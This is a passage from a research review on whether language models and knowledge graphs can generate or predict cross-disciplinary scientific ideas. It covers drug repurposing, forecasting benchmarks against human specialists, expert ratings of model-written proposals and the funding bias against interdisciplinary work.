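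If this is right, scientists are missing many good ideas that combine the knowledge of separate groups. However, the scores were calculated rather than measured in experiments, and Tshitoyan and colleagues found that one set of calculated power factors had a rank correlation of only 31% with measured ones. Word embeddings did better, at 59%, though researchers had probably already written about many of the materials in that comparison. The alien hypotheses are good evidence that scientists overlook plausible combinations, but weaker evidence that the combinations work.

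### Baricitinib for COVID-19

One graph search did lead to large trials in patients. In January 2020, scientists at BenevolentAI, a London drug discovery company, looked for approved drugs that might treat the new coronavirus. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) gives the company's account. The scientists added about 40,000 relations from recent papers on coronaviruses to an existing knowledge graph, then searched it for the human proteins most associated with the virus and found 556.

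The scientists then added and removed proteins over three rounds, guided by literature searches. They noticed a cluster involved in endocytosis, a process that brings outside material into cells and that the virus might use to enter them. Severe COVID-19 also involves harmful inflammation, so they searched the graph for approved drugs that act on both endocytosis and inflammatory signalling, and found 16. They chose baricitinib, an arthritis drug, by comparing how strongly each drug binds its targets with how much of it reaches the blood at normal doses. The search took 48 hours, and they published the suggestion in February.

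The trials had mixed but mostly favourable results. In ACTT-2, which compared baricitinib plus the antiviral remdesivir with remdesivir alone in 1,033 patients, those on baricitinib recovered about a day sooner. *Efficacy and safety of baricitinib in hospitalized adults* reports that COV-BARRIER missed its main goal of reducing progression to more intensive breathing support or death. However, 62 of 764 patients on baricitinib died, compared with 100 of 761 on placebo. The largest trial, which Abani, Abbas and colleagues (2022) reported in *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, had 8,156 patients. In that trial, 514 of 4,148 patients on baricitinib died (12.4%), compared with 546 of 4,008 receiving usual care (13.6%). Overall, the drug seems to prevent a small number of deaths.

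It is less certain that baricitinib works for the reason the search suggested. The drug was already known to reduce inflammation, so the unusual part of the prediction was that it would also keep the virus out of cells. Laboratory tests in *Mechanism of baricitinib supports artificial intelligence‐predicted testing in COVID‐19 patients* confirmed that it binds strongly to AAK1, a protein that regulates endocytosis. But in monkeys it reduced lung inflammation without lowering the amount of virus, according to *Two Years into the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Smith and colleagues still think an antiviral effect may explain some of the benefit. If it doesn't, the graph helped the scientists choose a good drug for partly the wrong reason, and doctors looking for anti-inflammatory drugs might well have tried it anyway.

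People also made most of the important choices, which Smith and colleagues describe as a strength of the method. They mention another group that used a graph to propose 41 approved drugs for COVID-19. Of these, steroids showed some benefit, hydroxychloroquine generally did not, and the rest had apparently not been through randomized trials by 2021. One success from one company is therefore weak evidence of how often graph searches succeed.

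### What language models changed

Language models can help with the oldest problems in this field because they can identify the claims in sentences. Preiss gave a language model ten annotated abstracts as examples and asked it to extract relations from others. A standard program then joined the relations from January and February 2023 papers into candidate links, and Preiss checked which of these links appeared in papers from March 2023 to December 2024.

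With SemRep's relations, the program proposed 207,123 links, of which 0.32% (roughly 660) were later reported. With the language model's relations, it proposed 124,086, of which 0.45% (roughly 560) were later reported. The language model's relations therefore gave a higher success rate but fewer later-reported links. Both rates are so low partly because the follow-up period was short.

Preiss then used language models to filter out proposed links that were already known. In samples of 1,000, the filter classified 28% of the SemRep links and 19% of the others as known. But when Preiss gave three models drug and disease pairs from clinical trials that began in May 2024 or later, they classified between 40% and 70% of those as known too. Preiss looked at ten such cases and found that in nine, the trial compared a possible new treatment with established ones that had a published connection to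 it. The filter may therefore discard new ideas that are close to existing knowledge.

*SKiM-GPT* (Freeman, Millikin and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to weigh the evidence for each candidate connection. It first finds terms that appear together in abstracts more often than chance would predict. A small language model then removes irrelevant abstracts, such as those where "AHR" stands for "adjusted hazard ratio" rather than a gene. A larger model reads the rest and scores the hypothesis from −2 (strongly refuted) to +2 (strongly supported).

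The program's scores for 14 hypotheses about drugs, genes and diseases agreed closely with those of four biologists (a weighted kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). But all four had co-written the paper, and two had chosen the hypotheses. In a separate search for breast cancer drugs, the program correctly judged 19 of the 20 strongest candidates. Most of these were treatments doctors already used or had tried, so the test shows that the program can tell known facts from errors, which is easier than judging a new idea.

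The saving in labour may matter more. The program assessed 159 abstracts in about 14 minutes for $8.62, while each biologist took more than eight hours. At that price, reading ten abstracts for each of the 3,500 candidates in the invented example would cost about $1,900. An ordinary laboratory can now afford to check every candidate's evidence, which used to be impractical. As in the citation studies, though, unpublished failures are missing from the evidence.

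Language models can also propose links directly. According to Preiss, early attempts tended to produce shallow ideas or repeat well-established facts. Kastrin and colleagues describe one remedy, SciMON, which compares each idea with published work and revises it until it differs enough from that work. Those results came from models that are now several generations old.

*MOOSE-Chem* (2024) set a task closer to Swanson's. It gave a language model the background to each of 51 chemistry papers published in 2024, along with a large collection of other papers. The model had to find the papers that had inspired each hypothesis, then reconstruct the hypothesis. *ResearchBench* (2025) extended this approach to 12 disciplines and found that models were good at picking out the inspirations. This is encouraging, because the useful paper often has no obvious connection with the problem. But the collection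 always contained the right papers, and somebody had already chosen a problem that those papers could solve.

In *GAPMAP*, Salem, White and colleagues used almost 1,500 documents, mainly to test whether models could identify gaps in biomedical knowledge that the text implied but did not state. They report that the models did this well and that larger models often did better. Such a gap could be a starting point for open discovery, although Swanson's random search suggests that most gaps are ordinary.

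### When the model already knows the answer

All retrospective tests of language models face the problem of leakage. Fish oil and Raynaud's is the standard example in this field, so any recent model will have been trained on many accounts of it. Freeman and colleagues demonstrated the effect by asking their program, without giving it any abstracts, whether 20 approved breast cancer drugs help patients. It typically gave the highest score from memory. When they supplied invented abstracts that reported no benefit, its judgments followed the abstracts. Text that clearly contradicts the program's memory can evidently override it, but evidence from before a discovery is usually ambiguous, and memory could then easily determine its answer.

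Removing the test questions from the training text isn't enough, because the same facts may remain in a paraphrase or another language. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites audits that found leakage of 1% to 45% on popular question-answering tests. Preiss's time-sliced test also has a small gap of this kind, because the model that extracted the relations had training data up to October 2023, about eight months past its intended cutoff.

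Researchers can tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date, but they have to check that it does. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) measures how often models reveal later events despite such an instruction. On one task, it also scores the accuracy of their claims, so that a model can't do well by refusing to answer or being vague. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) breaks a model's reasoning into separate claims, identifies those the model could not have known at the time, and weights each by its influence on the prediction. This second method should catch leaks that appear in the reasoning, but it can't detect a memory that affects which idea a model prefers without appearing there.

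Leakage doesn't always inflate scores. *IdeaTaste* compared two models from 2025 with four from 2026. The 2025 models' training data ended before the human papers they were meant to anticipate were published, while the 2026 models might have seen some of those papers. The newer models were better at citing the same literature as the human authors (28% against 22%) but worse at matching their ideas (14% against 26%). If they had been reproducing the papers from memory, they should have matched the ideas more often.

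The cleanest solution is to train a model only on text from before the discovery. Tshitoyan and colleagues did this with their word embeddings, which were small enough to train 18 times. It is much harder with a large language model, because training is expensive and web pages often carry the wrong date or include later edits. Economists have nevertheless built a series of small language models, each trained only on text from before a given year (*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, 2025). They tested the models on predicting share prices from news, but the same training method could be used for science.

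Even if a model were trained only on text from before a discovery, the test question could still contain a hint. Asking a model trained on text up to 1985 whether fish oil might help people with Raynaud's gives it the link that Swanson had to find. A fair test would name only the disease, or no disease at all, and would count everything the model proposed. The model would also have far less training text than current models, so its failure would prove little. But if it put fish oil near the top of a short list, that would be strong evidence that a language model can make a connection that no specialist had published.

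## Forecasting tests: models against specialists at predicting results

Researchers can also test models on studies published after the models' training data ended, which reduces the risk that the models have already seen the results. Asking specialists the same questions shows whether a model predicts better than they do. In most of these tests, the model or specialist chooses between outcomes or ideas written by someone else, so the tests measure judgment rather than the ability to have new ideas.

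### Predicting neuroscience results

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract, with the same background and methods but a different main result. For example, they replaced "decreases" with "increases", or swapped the roles of two brain regions, and adjusted related phrases so that the abstract still made sense. Test-takers had to pick the real version.

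The 171 neuroscientists who took the test had about ten years' experience on average. Most were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff, and each judged about six of the 200 pairs. The models didn't answer in words. Luo and colleagues instead measured each version's perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text less surprising. For a text $X$ made up of $t$ pieces $x_i$, it is

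$$\mathrm{PPL}(X)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_i \log p(x_i\,|\,x_{<i})\Big)$$

where $p(x_i|x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to each piece after reading the ones before it. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for the neuroscientists. The human score rose to 66.2% when it included only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on a given abstract. The models scored higher in all five subfields of neuroscience tested.

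Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the abstracts. If an ordinary compression program can't shrink a text much but a model predicts it well, the text probably appeared many times in the model's training data. The Gettysburg Address fit this pattern. The BrainBench abstracts didn't, but neither did scientific papers known to be in one model's training data, so the check would probably miss an abstract that appeared there only once. It is more reassuring that the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, and that a small model whose training data excluded the test abstracts also did well.

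The researchers then showed the models only the sentences that contained the altered results. The models did much worse, so they must have been using the background and methods. They also did worse when the surrounding sentences came from other abstracts in the same subfield. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models integrate information across the abstract. This kind of integration relates a study's methods to its results, which is different from combining knowledge across fields.

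The background section of an abstract may also hint at the result, because scientists write it after they know the result and tend to introduce the ideas that the result bears on. The neuroscientists saw the same hints, but the models may have been better at using them, and neither would have these hints when forecasting an experiment that hasn't been run.

### Wider reading or less noise?

BrainBench gives some evidence about why the models beat the experts. Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, trained a model with only 124 million parameters on neuroscience papers, and it matched the experts. It was trained on almost nothing else, so it can't have drawn on distant fields. It could have combined subfields, since neuroscience ranges from psychology to molecular biology, but the simplest explanation is that it was trained on far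 more neuroscience than any neuroscientist has read.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* found that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench. This suggests they were learning statistical patterns in the literature. The patterns weren't necessarily shallow, because reversed text still records which methods go with which results.

Less noise in the models' answers could also explain much of the gap. If every neuroscientist had a 63.4% chance of being right on every question, and their errors were independent, a majority vote of eleven would be right about 82% of the time. That would match the models' score without any knowledge that the neuroscientists lacked. An actual panel would do worse because real errors are never fully independent, but Luo and colleagues compared the models with individuals, not panels.

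People and models also found different questions hard. The rank correlation in difficulty between people and models was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* tested ways of combining their answers on 100 further pairs written by GPT-4. According to Luo and colleagues, the combination beat either alone, so the neuroscientists evidently contributed something that the models missed.

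### Predicting which research idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, set a task closer to research taste. They collected pairs of methods that AI papers had compared on at least three benchmarks (standard tests of performance). The task was to predict which method won on more benchmarks, using descriptions that left out the results. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search for related papers from before June 2024. It chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 pairs that each included at least one newer method.

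To compare the system with experts, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Each of the 45 pairs went to five researchers who knew the topic, and they spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best researcher on each topic would have been right on 27 (60%), but Wen and colleagues chose these people by their scores on the same test, which inflates that figure. Because the sample is small, the system's true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 77%.

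Noise is a poor explanation here, because the researchers' answers had already been combined by majority vote. Voting helps only if the individual voters do better than chance, and there is little sign that these researchers did. Their answers matched the majority 75% of the time, compared with about 69% expected if five people answered by tossing coins.

Wide reading doesn't explain the result either, because GPT-4.1 without the extra training had read just as much and could search the same papers, but scored only about 52%. The difference came from training on the outcomes of 6,000 solved examples, which the researchers weren't given to practise on. The system's advantage over specialists may therefore come mainly from practice with feedback, which would help it even if its knowledge were no greater than theirs.

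Wen and colleagues tried to rule out shortcuts, such as always choosing the longer or newer idea. They had a language model suggest other features that might give away the answer, and kept 289 of them. When a feature favored the wrong idea, the system was still right 68.5% of the time on average, so shortcuts probably explain only part of its success. The system also chose correctly in 21 of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas. Using unpublished ideas avoids leakage entirely, but random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time.

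### Fields left out of training

Wen and colleagues took all their examples from AI research. If training can teach a general kind of taste, a model should also improve in fields it wasn't trained on. Three studies from 2026 tested this prediction.

Tong and colleagues trained models to predict which of two papers had more citations. They also trained versions on computer science alone. The table shows how one mid-sized model did in other fields.

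| Field | Before training | Trained on computer science only | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79.9% | 83.3% | 89.7% |
| Physics | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
| Other fields | 63.9% | 71.2% | 77.4% |

Training on computer science alone produced between a third and a half of the improvement that training on all fields did, though in an older model of similar size it produced just as much. Tong and colleagues' models, trained on all fields, also became better at predicting peer reviewers' scores and online attention, and they still improved on pairs of papers that shared an author or a topic.

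Other results are less encouraging. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model on pairs of ideas from natural language processing. On new pairs from that area it scored 77.1%, and GPT-5 scored 61.1%. On pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. GPT-5 had no special training for either set, so its lower score suggests that the second set was harder. But the small model's 16-point lead had gone. It had still learned something general, because it scored below 13% on these pairs before training. (Mule and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and required two correct answers, so random guessing would score about 25%.)

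Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to read a short research pitch and predict which of four tiers of journal had published the study. They also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to judge pitches in management research. Individual experts were right 36.2% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the pitches that produced a clear winner, and the best trained model was right on 59.2% of all the pitches. Voting therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between individual experts and the model, which suggests that noise in individual judgments explains part of it. Eleven leading models without this training averaged 31.1%, so broad training again gave little advantage.

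The models trained on management averaged 32% to 38% in seven other social sciences, while models trained on those fields averaged 58% to 65%. Much of what the management models had learned was evidently specific to management journals. Gong and colleagues also warn that their models may inherit journals' preference for incremental over novel work.

Even perfect transfer between fields would not be the same as combining knowledge from them. A model might learn from computer science that widely applicable methods attract citations, then apply that rule in physics without combining facts from the two fields. Each of Tong and colleagues' pairs came from a single field, so their test can't show whether a model judges cross-field ideas well. Neither they nor Mule and colleagues compared their models with human specialists.

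### Harder tests in the laboratory sciences

Models have been less successful at predicting experiments when they aren't given a nearly complete abstract. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in 33 subfields of physics, biology and chemistry. Some ask for a number or an explanation, which is harder than choosing between two abstracts. Models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts about 20%.

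The experts were much better than the models at recognising which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the experiments. A laboratory could therefore make better use of the experts' forecasts, even though some models had higher overall scores.

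Sehwag and colleagues also tested whether background knowledge helped. The models' accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points when experts selected the relevant findings from earlier papers, but often fell when the models wrote their own background notes. This is a bad sign for combining knowledge across fields, which depends on picking out the few relevant facts from a large literature. But the models tested included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are no longer the best available.

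*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, running as AI agents, on ranking experiments by their measured outcomes, such as the yield of a chemical reaction. The agents could search the web and run simulations for up to eight hours. A perfect ranking scored 1 and random rankings averaged 0. On 100 tasks from published papers, the best agent averaged 0.478, though the organisers had chosen many of these tasks partly for their difficulty. On another 16 tasks, drawn from unpublished experiments and chosen without regard to any model's score, twelve of the thirteen agents did significantly better than chance.

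The agents' rankings correlated more closely with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). The agents seem to share many mistaken assumptions, which averaging their answers would not remove. Tu and colleagues report no comparison with specialists, so it isn't clear whether a chemist would have done better.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people and GPT-4o were given the same evidence about 100 advances in AI research, and the people were better at predicting what would happen and when. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so this is weak evidence about current models.

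### The comparison that nobody has made

None of these studies separately compares models with specialists on questions that need knowledge from two fields, and no other published study seems to have done so. It therefore isn't known whether combining fields contributes to the models' advantage.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt. It tested 28 models on questions about experimental data in chemistry, biology and materials science. The models averaged 38.6% on 602 questions within one discipline and 32.0% on 514 questions that spanned several. The second group may have been harder for other reasons, and many errors came from misreading images. More importantly, the paper gives no scores for specialists. If specialists scored 40% on the first group and 20% on the second, for example, the models would have an advantage only on the questions that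 spanned several disciplines.

By contrast, *Unfolding the Interdisciplinary Complexities of Climate Science* (2026) reports that a model trained on climate science performed better on specialised tasks as they involved more disciplines. Its performance rose by about 19%, compared with about 5% for the model it was built from. This suggests that training can improve how a model handles interdisciplinary questions, but these figures don't compare the model with specialists either.

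A better test would use some questions that need only one field and others that need two. Pairs of specialists would discuss each question before answering. Both would come from the relevant field on one-field questions, and one from each field on two-field questions. Without this, a model could win just by knowing both subjects, which is closer to skill selection. If $M$ is the model's accuracy and $P$ is the pairs' accuracy, the quantity of interest is

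$$(M_{\text{two fields}}-P_{\text{two fields}})-(M_{\text{one field}}-P_{\text{one field}})$$

Suppose the model scores 80% and the pairs 70% on one-field questions, and 75% and 55% respectively on two-field questions. The model's lead grows from 10 to 20 points, so 10 of those 20 points are specific to questions that cross fields.

That alone wouldn't show how the model got its answers, since two specialists might communicate badly. Researchers could also train small models on one field, on the other, and on both, with the same total amount of text. Similarly, Luo and colleagues suggest adding papers from related fields such as psychology to a neuroscience model's training to see whether its predictions improve. The results would differ depending on which explanation for a model's advantage is correct.

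| Source of the model's advantage | What the test should find |
|---|---|
| Less noise (skill denoising) | A vote among enough specialists catches up with the model |
| Wider reading within one field | A model trained on that field alone keeps the advantage |
| Practice with feedback | Specialists catch up after studying the same solved examples |
| Combining fields | The lead grows on two-field questions, and shrinks there if either field is removed from training |

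The test would have to be large. If 50 of BrainBench's 200 questions needed two subfields, the standard error on the change in a single model's lead would be roughly 7 percentage points, so a 10-point change could easily be chance. Detecting a change of that size reliably would take closer to a thousand questions. SciPredict's 405 questions cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of experts' time, so a thousand would cost about $830,000 at that rate. Questions in the style of BrainBench should be much cheaper, because GPT-4 wrote 100 that were close in quality to the ones neuroscientists wrote.

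## Expert ratings of cross-field ideas written by models

In most forecasting tests, models judge ideas that people wrote, but some researchers have instead asked scientists to rate ideas that models wrote. Rating an idea takes minutes, while carrying it out can take years, so these studies can cover thousands of ideas. But a rating only measures a scientist's opinion, and specialists are poorly qualified to judge ideas partly outside their field.

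### Ideas that join two scientists' work

In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) tested SciMuse, a system that suggests joint projects for pairs of researchers. They recruited 110 research group leaders from the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, and paired each with colleagues, some from the same institute and others from a quite different domain, such as a physicist with a historian. GPT-4 was given the titles of both people's recent papers, generated ways to combine their work, criticised its own suggestions and wrote up a project. The group leader rated the project from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting) without knowing who the colleague was.

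The 4,451 ratings averaged 2.40, and the most common rating was 1. But 24.9% of the ideas scored 4 or 5, which is a useful rate for suggestions that take almost no effort to produce.

For two thirds of the ideas, GPT-4 also received one concept from each person's work. Some of these pairs were random, and others were chosen by a program that had analysed 58 million papers to predict which new pairs would attract many citations. The average interest rating was 2.45 for ideas from random pairs, 2.35 for ideas from predicted pairs, and 2.41 for ideas written without supplied concepts. Choosing pairs by predicted citations didn't make the ideas more interesting, and may have made them slightly less so.

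Interest also fell by about 0.3 points for each standard deviation of distance between the two researchers' topics. This could mean that the group leaders found cross-field ideas less interesting in general, but Gu and Krenn point out that the rater was always one of the two researchers. A project with a more distant colleague was also further from the rater's own work, so the group leaders may have preferred projects close to what they already do. Researchers would need ratings from people outside the pair to separate the two explanations.

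A small comparison with human ideas found no clear difference. Seven doctoral students wrote 148 ideas from the same kind of information the models received, with ten minutes per idea and no internet access. Six group leaders gave these ideas an average rating of 2.47, compared with 2.50 for GPT-4's ideas and 2.58 for GPT-5.2's. The sample is too small to rule out modest differences. Still, GPT-5.2's ideas scored only slightly higher than GPT-4's, which is surprising because GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model.

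### Before and after the experiments

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a model with specialists more carefully, though within a single field. Forty-nine paid researchers in natural language processing each wrote one idea about new ways of prompting language models, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Another model then rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide their origin, and 79 researchers reviewed them.

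The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.84 for the researchers' ideas. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers may not have offered their best work, since 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it around the top 43% of their past ideas. Reviewers also disagreed a great deal. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas were among the best and worst 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

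In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers to carry out an idea from either a person or the model. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and wrote a short paper, which new reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
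|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's scores fell significantly more than the researchers' on all four measures. The model's final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

Part of the fall came from impractical plans. Six of the model's ideas called for human evaluation, often by native speakers or other experts, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic evaluation instead. Leaving out these six projects didn't change the conclusion. A more important reason seems to be that the first reviewers often assumed a method would work, while the later ones could see whether it had. A disappointing experiment doesn't make an idea less original, so the novelty ratings probably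 fell because the first reviewers had overestimated how new the model's ideas were.

Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the correlation for excitement about the model's ideas was moderately negative. Specialists' ratings, even of ideas in their own field, were therefore a poor guide to how the projects would turn out. The model dates from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about what current models can do, but the problem with ratings applies to ideas from any model.

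### Ideas that someone had already published

An idea can also look new because the reviewer hasn't read the paper it came from. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to presume that 50 research proposals and papers written by models were copied, and to look for their sources. Most of the proposals came from the same system Si and colleagues used. When an expert found a close match, the researchers asked the people who wrote the earlier paper to check the match.

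The original authors confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either matched an earlier method step by step or borrowed a large part of it without credit. The figure rises to 36% if cases where the authors couldn't be reached are included. One confirmed case was a proposal that Si and colleagues had published as an example of their system's work. It described a known way of measuring a model's uncertainty, but renamed the original paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph".

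Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume copying, which may have made them too ready to find it. In four cases, the original authors lowered the experts' scores substantially. The experts didn't examine human proposals in the same way, and people also reinvent or borrow methods, so it isn't clear that the models were worse.

Such copying is probably harder to notice in cross-field ideas. A neuroscientist who reads a proposal based on a materials science paper is unlikely to recognise the source, and may give the proposal a high score for novelty. Software also misses some copies. GPT-4o recognised 89% of deliberately disguised copies when Gupta and Pruthi gave it the originals, but only 69% when it had to search for the originals itself.

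A borrowed method can still be valuable in its new field. A crystallographer solved a toxicology problem on InnoCentive, and the important contribution was recognising that a standard method fitted the problem. Reviewers searching strictly for copying might have marked that solution down. For cross-field ideas, it is more useful to ask whether anyone has applied the method to this problem before than whether the method itself is new.

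### Benchmarks for interdisciplinary ideas

*IDRBench* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can recognise which papers are worth combining. Experts identified 335 interdisciplinary papers and, for each, the two earlier papers from different disciplines that it mainly built on. In one task, a model received one of these earlier papers and had to find the other in a list of 30, alongside random papers from different disciplines. A model scored 1 for ranking the right paper first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. Models averaged between 0.45 and 0.66, while a random order would average about 0.13.

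These are good scores, but the task may be easier than it sounds. If a paper on brain tumours cites one paper from biology and another from computer science, the two cited papers may well both mention medical images. A model could match them by that shared subject without identifying a reason to combine them.

Models were less reliable when they had to decide whether a pair of papers was worth combining. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted nearly all the real pairs, but also about 58% of random pairs from different disciplines. People who checked a sample of 70 such random pairs thought only about 6% could plausibly lead to interdisciplinary research. A system that accepts pairs this readily would be little help in searching millions of them. Shen and colleagues also had six experts rate 60 ideas that this model wrote. The ratings were positive, but the experts scored whether the ideas combined the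 two papers correctly and clearly, which is a much lower standard than whether they were worth pursuing.

*More Than Can Be Said* (2026) reports that its system, InciteResearch, wrote proposals that scored higher on novelty and impact when their inspiration came from unrelated fields. Simply prompting a model with the same inspiration instead produced ideas that were less novel but easier to carry out. The scores came mostly from models acting as judges. In a check on 26 proposals about cancer prognosis, these judges agreed moderately well with expert professors (a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.75 between the professors).

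Other evidence also suggests caution about using models as judges. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that models had derived from the background of the scientists' own recent papers. When models rated the same hypotheses, the correlation with the scientists' scores never exceeded 0.35. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also cites research in which reviews written by models focused too little on novelty. This is a problem for studies such as *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (2026), which uses a model to judge whether an idea from another field would be non-obvious to experts. Asking experts would be better, although their ratings have a different weakness.

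### Judging half an idea

A specialist who reads a cross-field proposal usually knows only part of the subject. If specialists mark a proposal down for the part they can't judge, they will rate cross-field work lower than equally good work in one field.

Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, found a pattern that fits this. They examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to an Australian government funding programme over five years, including the rejected ones. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research codes and state what percentage of the project belonged to each. From these, Bromham and colleagues calculated a distance $d$ between 0 and 1. It is 0 for a project with a single code and approaches 1 when a project is evenly divided among very different fields, so biology with art scores higher than biochemistry with genetics.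 Their fitted formula for the chance of funding is

$$P(\text{funded})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,1.355+0.403\,d}}$$

This gives 20.5% for a project in one field and 14.7% for the most interdisciplinary projects, a fall of more than a quarter. The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for the main field, the number of investigators and the institution. It also appeared in nearly every field, so partners from fields that rarely win grants don't fully explain it.

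The study doesn't show that reviewers were wrong. Bromham and colleagues acknowledge that interdisciplinary proposals may be worse on average, perhaps because it is harder to write a focused proposal that covers two fields. But Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, argues that specialists may be poorly equipped to judge how a project will bring its fields together. In *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a survey about publishing interdisciplinary software engineering research, 14 participants described reviewers who lacked the necessary expertise. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025) reports a similar pattern in hiring, with top universities reluctant to hire interdisciplinary graduates even though these graduates publish more.

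A discount can arise even if reviewers are completely fair. Suppose an idea works only if both its neuroscience and its materials science are sound. A neuroscientist is 90% sure about the neuroscience but can't assess the materials science, and knows from experience that it is sound in about half of such ideas. The neuroscientist therefore gives the idea a 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% chance of working. A materials scientist could see that the materials science is 90% likely to be sound in some of these ideas and only 10% likely in others. The real chances are 81% for the good ideas and 9% for the bad ones, but the neuroscientist rates them all at 45%.

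If good and bad ideas are equally common, the neuroscientist's ratings are right on average. But a funder who supports only ideas rated above 60% would reject all of them, including those with an 81% chance of working, while accepting a pure neuroscience idea with the same chance. The Australian programme funded only about one proposal in five, so reviewers' uncertainty could have lowered the success rate of interdisciplinary proposals even if they were as good as the others.

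### What a model learns from the ratings

The same problem arose with the two specialists who each held one piece of evidence. A model trained to imitate the neuroscientist would answer 45% for both good and bad ideas, even if it had read enough materials science to tell them apart.

Adding ratings from materials scientists would help somewhat. If they are equally unsure about neuroscience, they would give the good ideas 45% and the bad ones 5%. Averaging these with the neuroscientist's ratings gives 45% for the good ideas and 25% for the bad ones. The good ideas now rank higher, but they still score far below 81%. Asking each specialist only about the half they know and multiplying the answers would work better, giving 81% for the good ideas and 9% for the bad ones. Someone would still have to judge whether the two halves fit together.

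SciMuse offers some evidence that models learn such preferences. Gu and Krenn trained a small neural network to predict which ideas the group leaders would rate 4 or 5. Its inputs described how an idea's two concepts were connected in the scientific literature, but didn't include the text of the idea. Of its top five choices, 49% scored 4 or 5, about twice the overall rate. The network couldn't distinguish between ideas about the same concepts, so it must have learned which kinds of combination the raters tended to like. Distance between the researchers was one of the strongest predictors of low interest, so the network probably learned to rank distant pairs lower.

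GPT-4o predicted the ratings slightly better than the network did, without any training on them. Given one idea that scored 4 or 5 and another that scored lower, it ranked the higher-rated one first 67% of the time, compared with 63% for the network. It was given the titles of the rater's recent papers, so it may simply have ranked ideas higher when they were close to the rater's work.

The survey by Bao and colleagues gives more direct evidence of which ideas scientists favour. Respondents were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated these as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. An extra point for likelihood of being true raised their willingness to adopt a hypothesis more than twice as much as an extra point for novelty. A model trained on willingness to adopt would therefore tend to favour familiar ideas.

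But that preference may be partly justified. The scientists were rating alternatives to a hypothesis from their own paper, and they had often already tested that hypothesis. If their data supported it, they had good reason to think similar hypotheses were true. The survey also wasn't designed to include cross-field ideas, so it can't show whether scientists rate those lower in particular.

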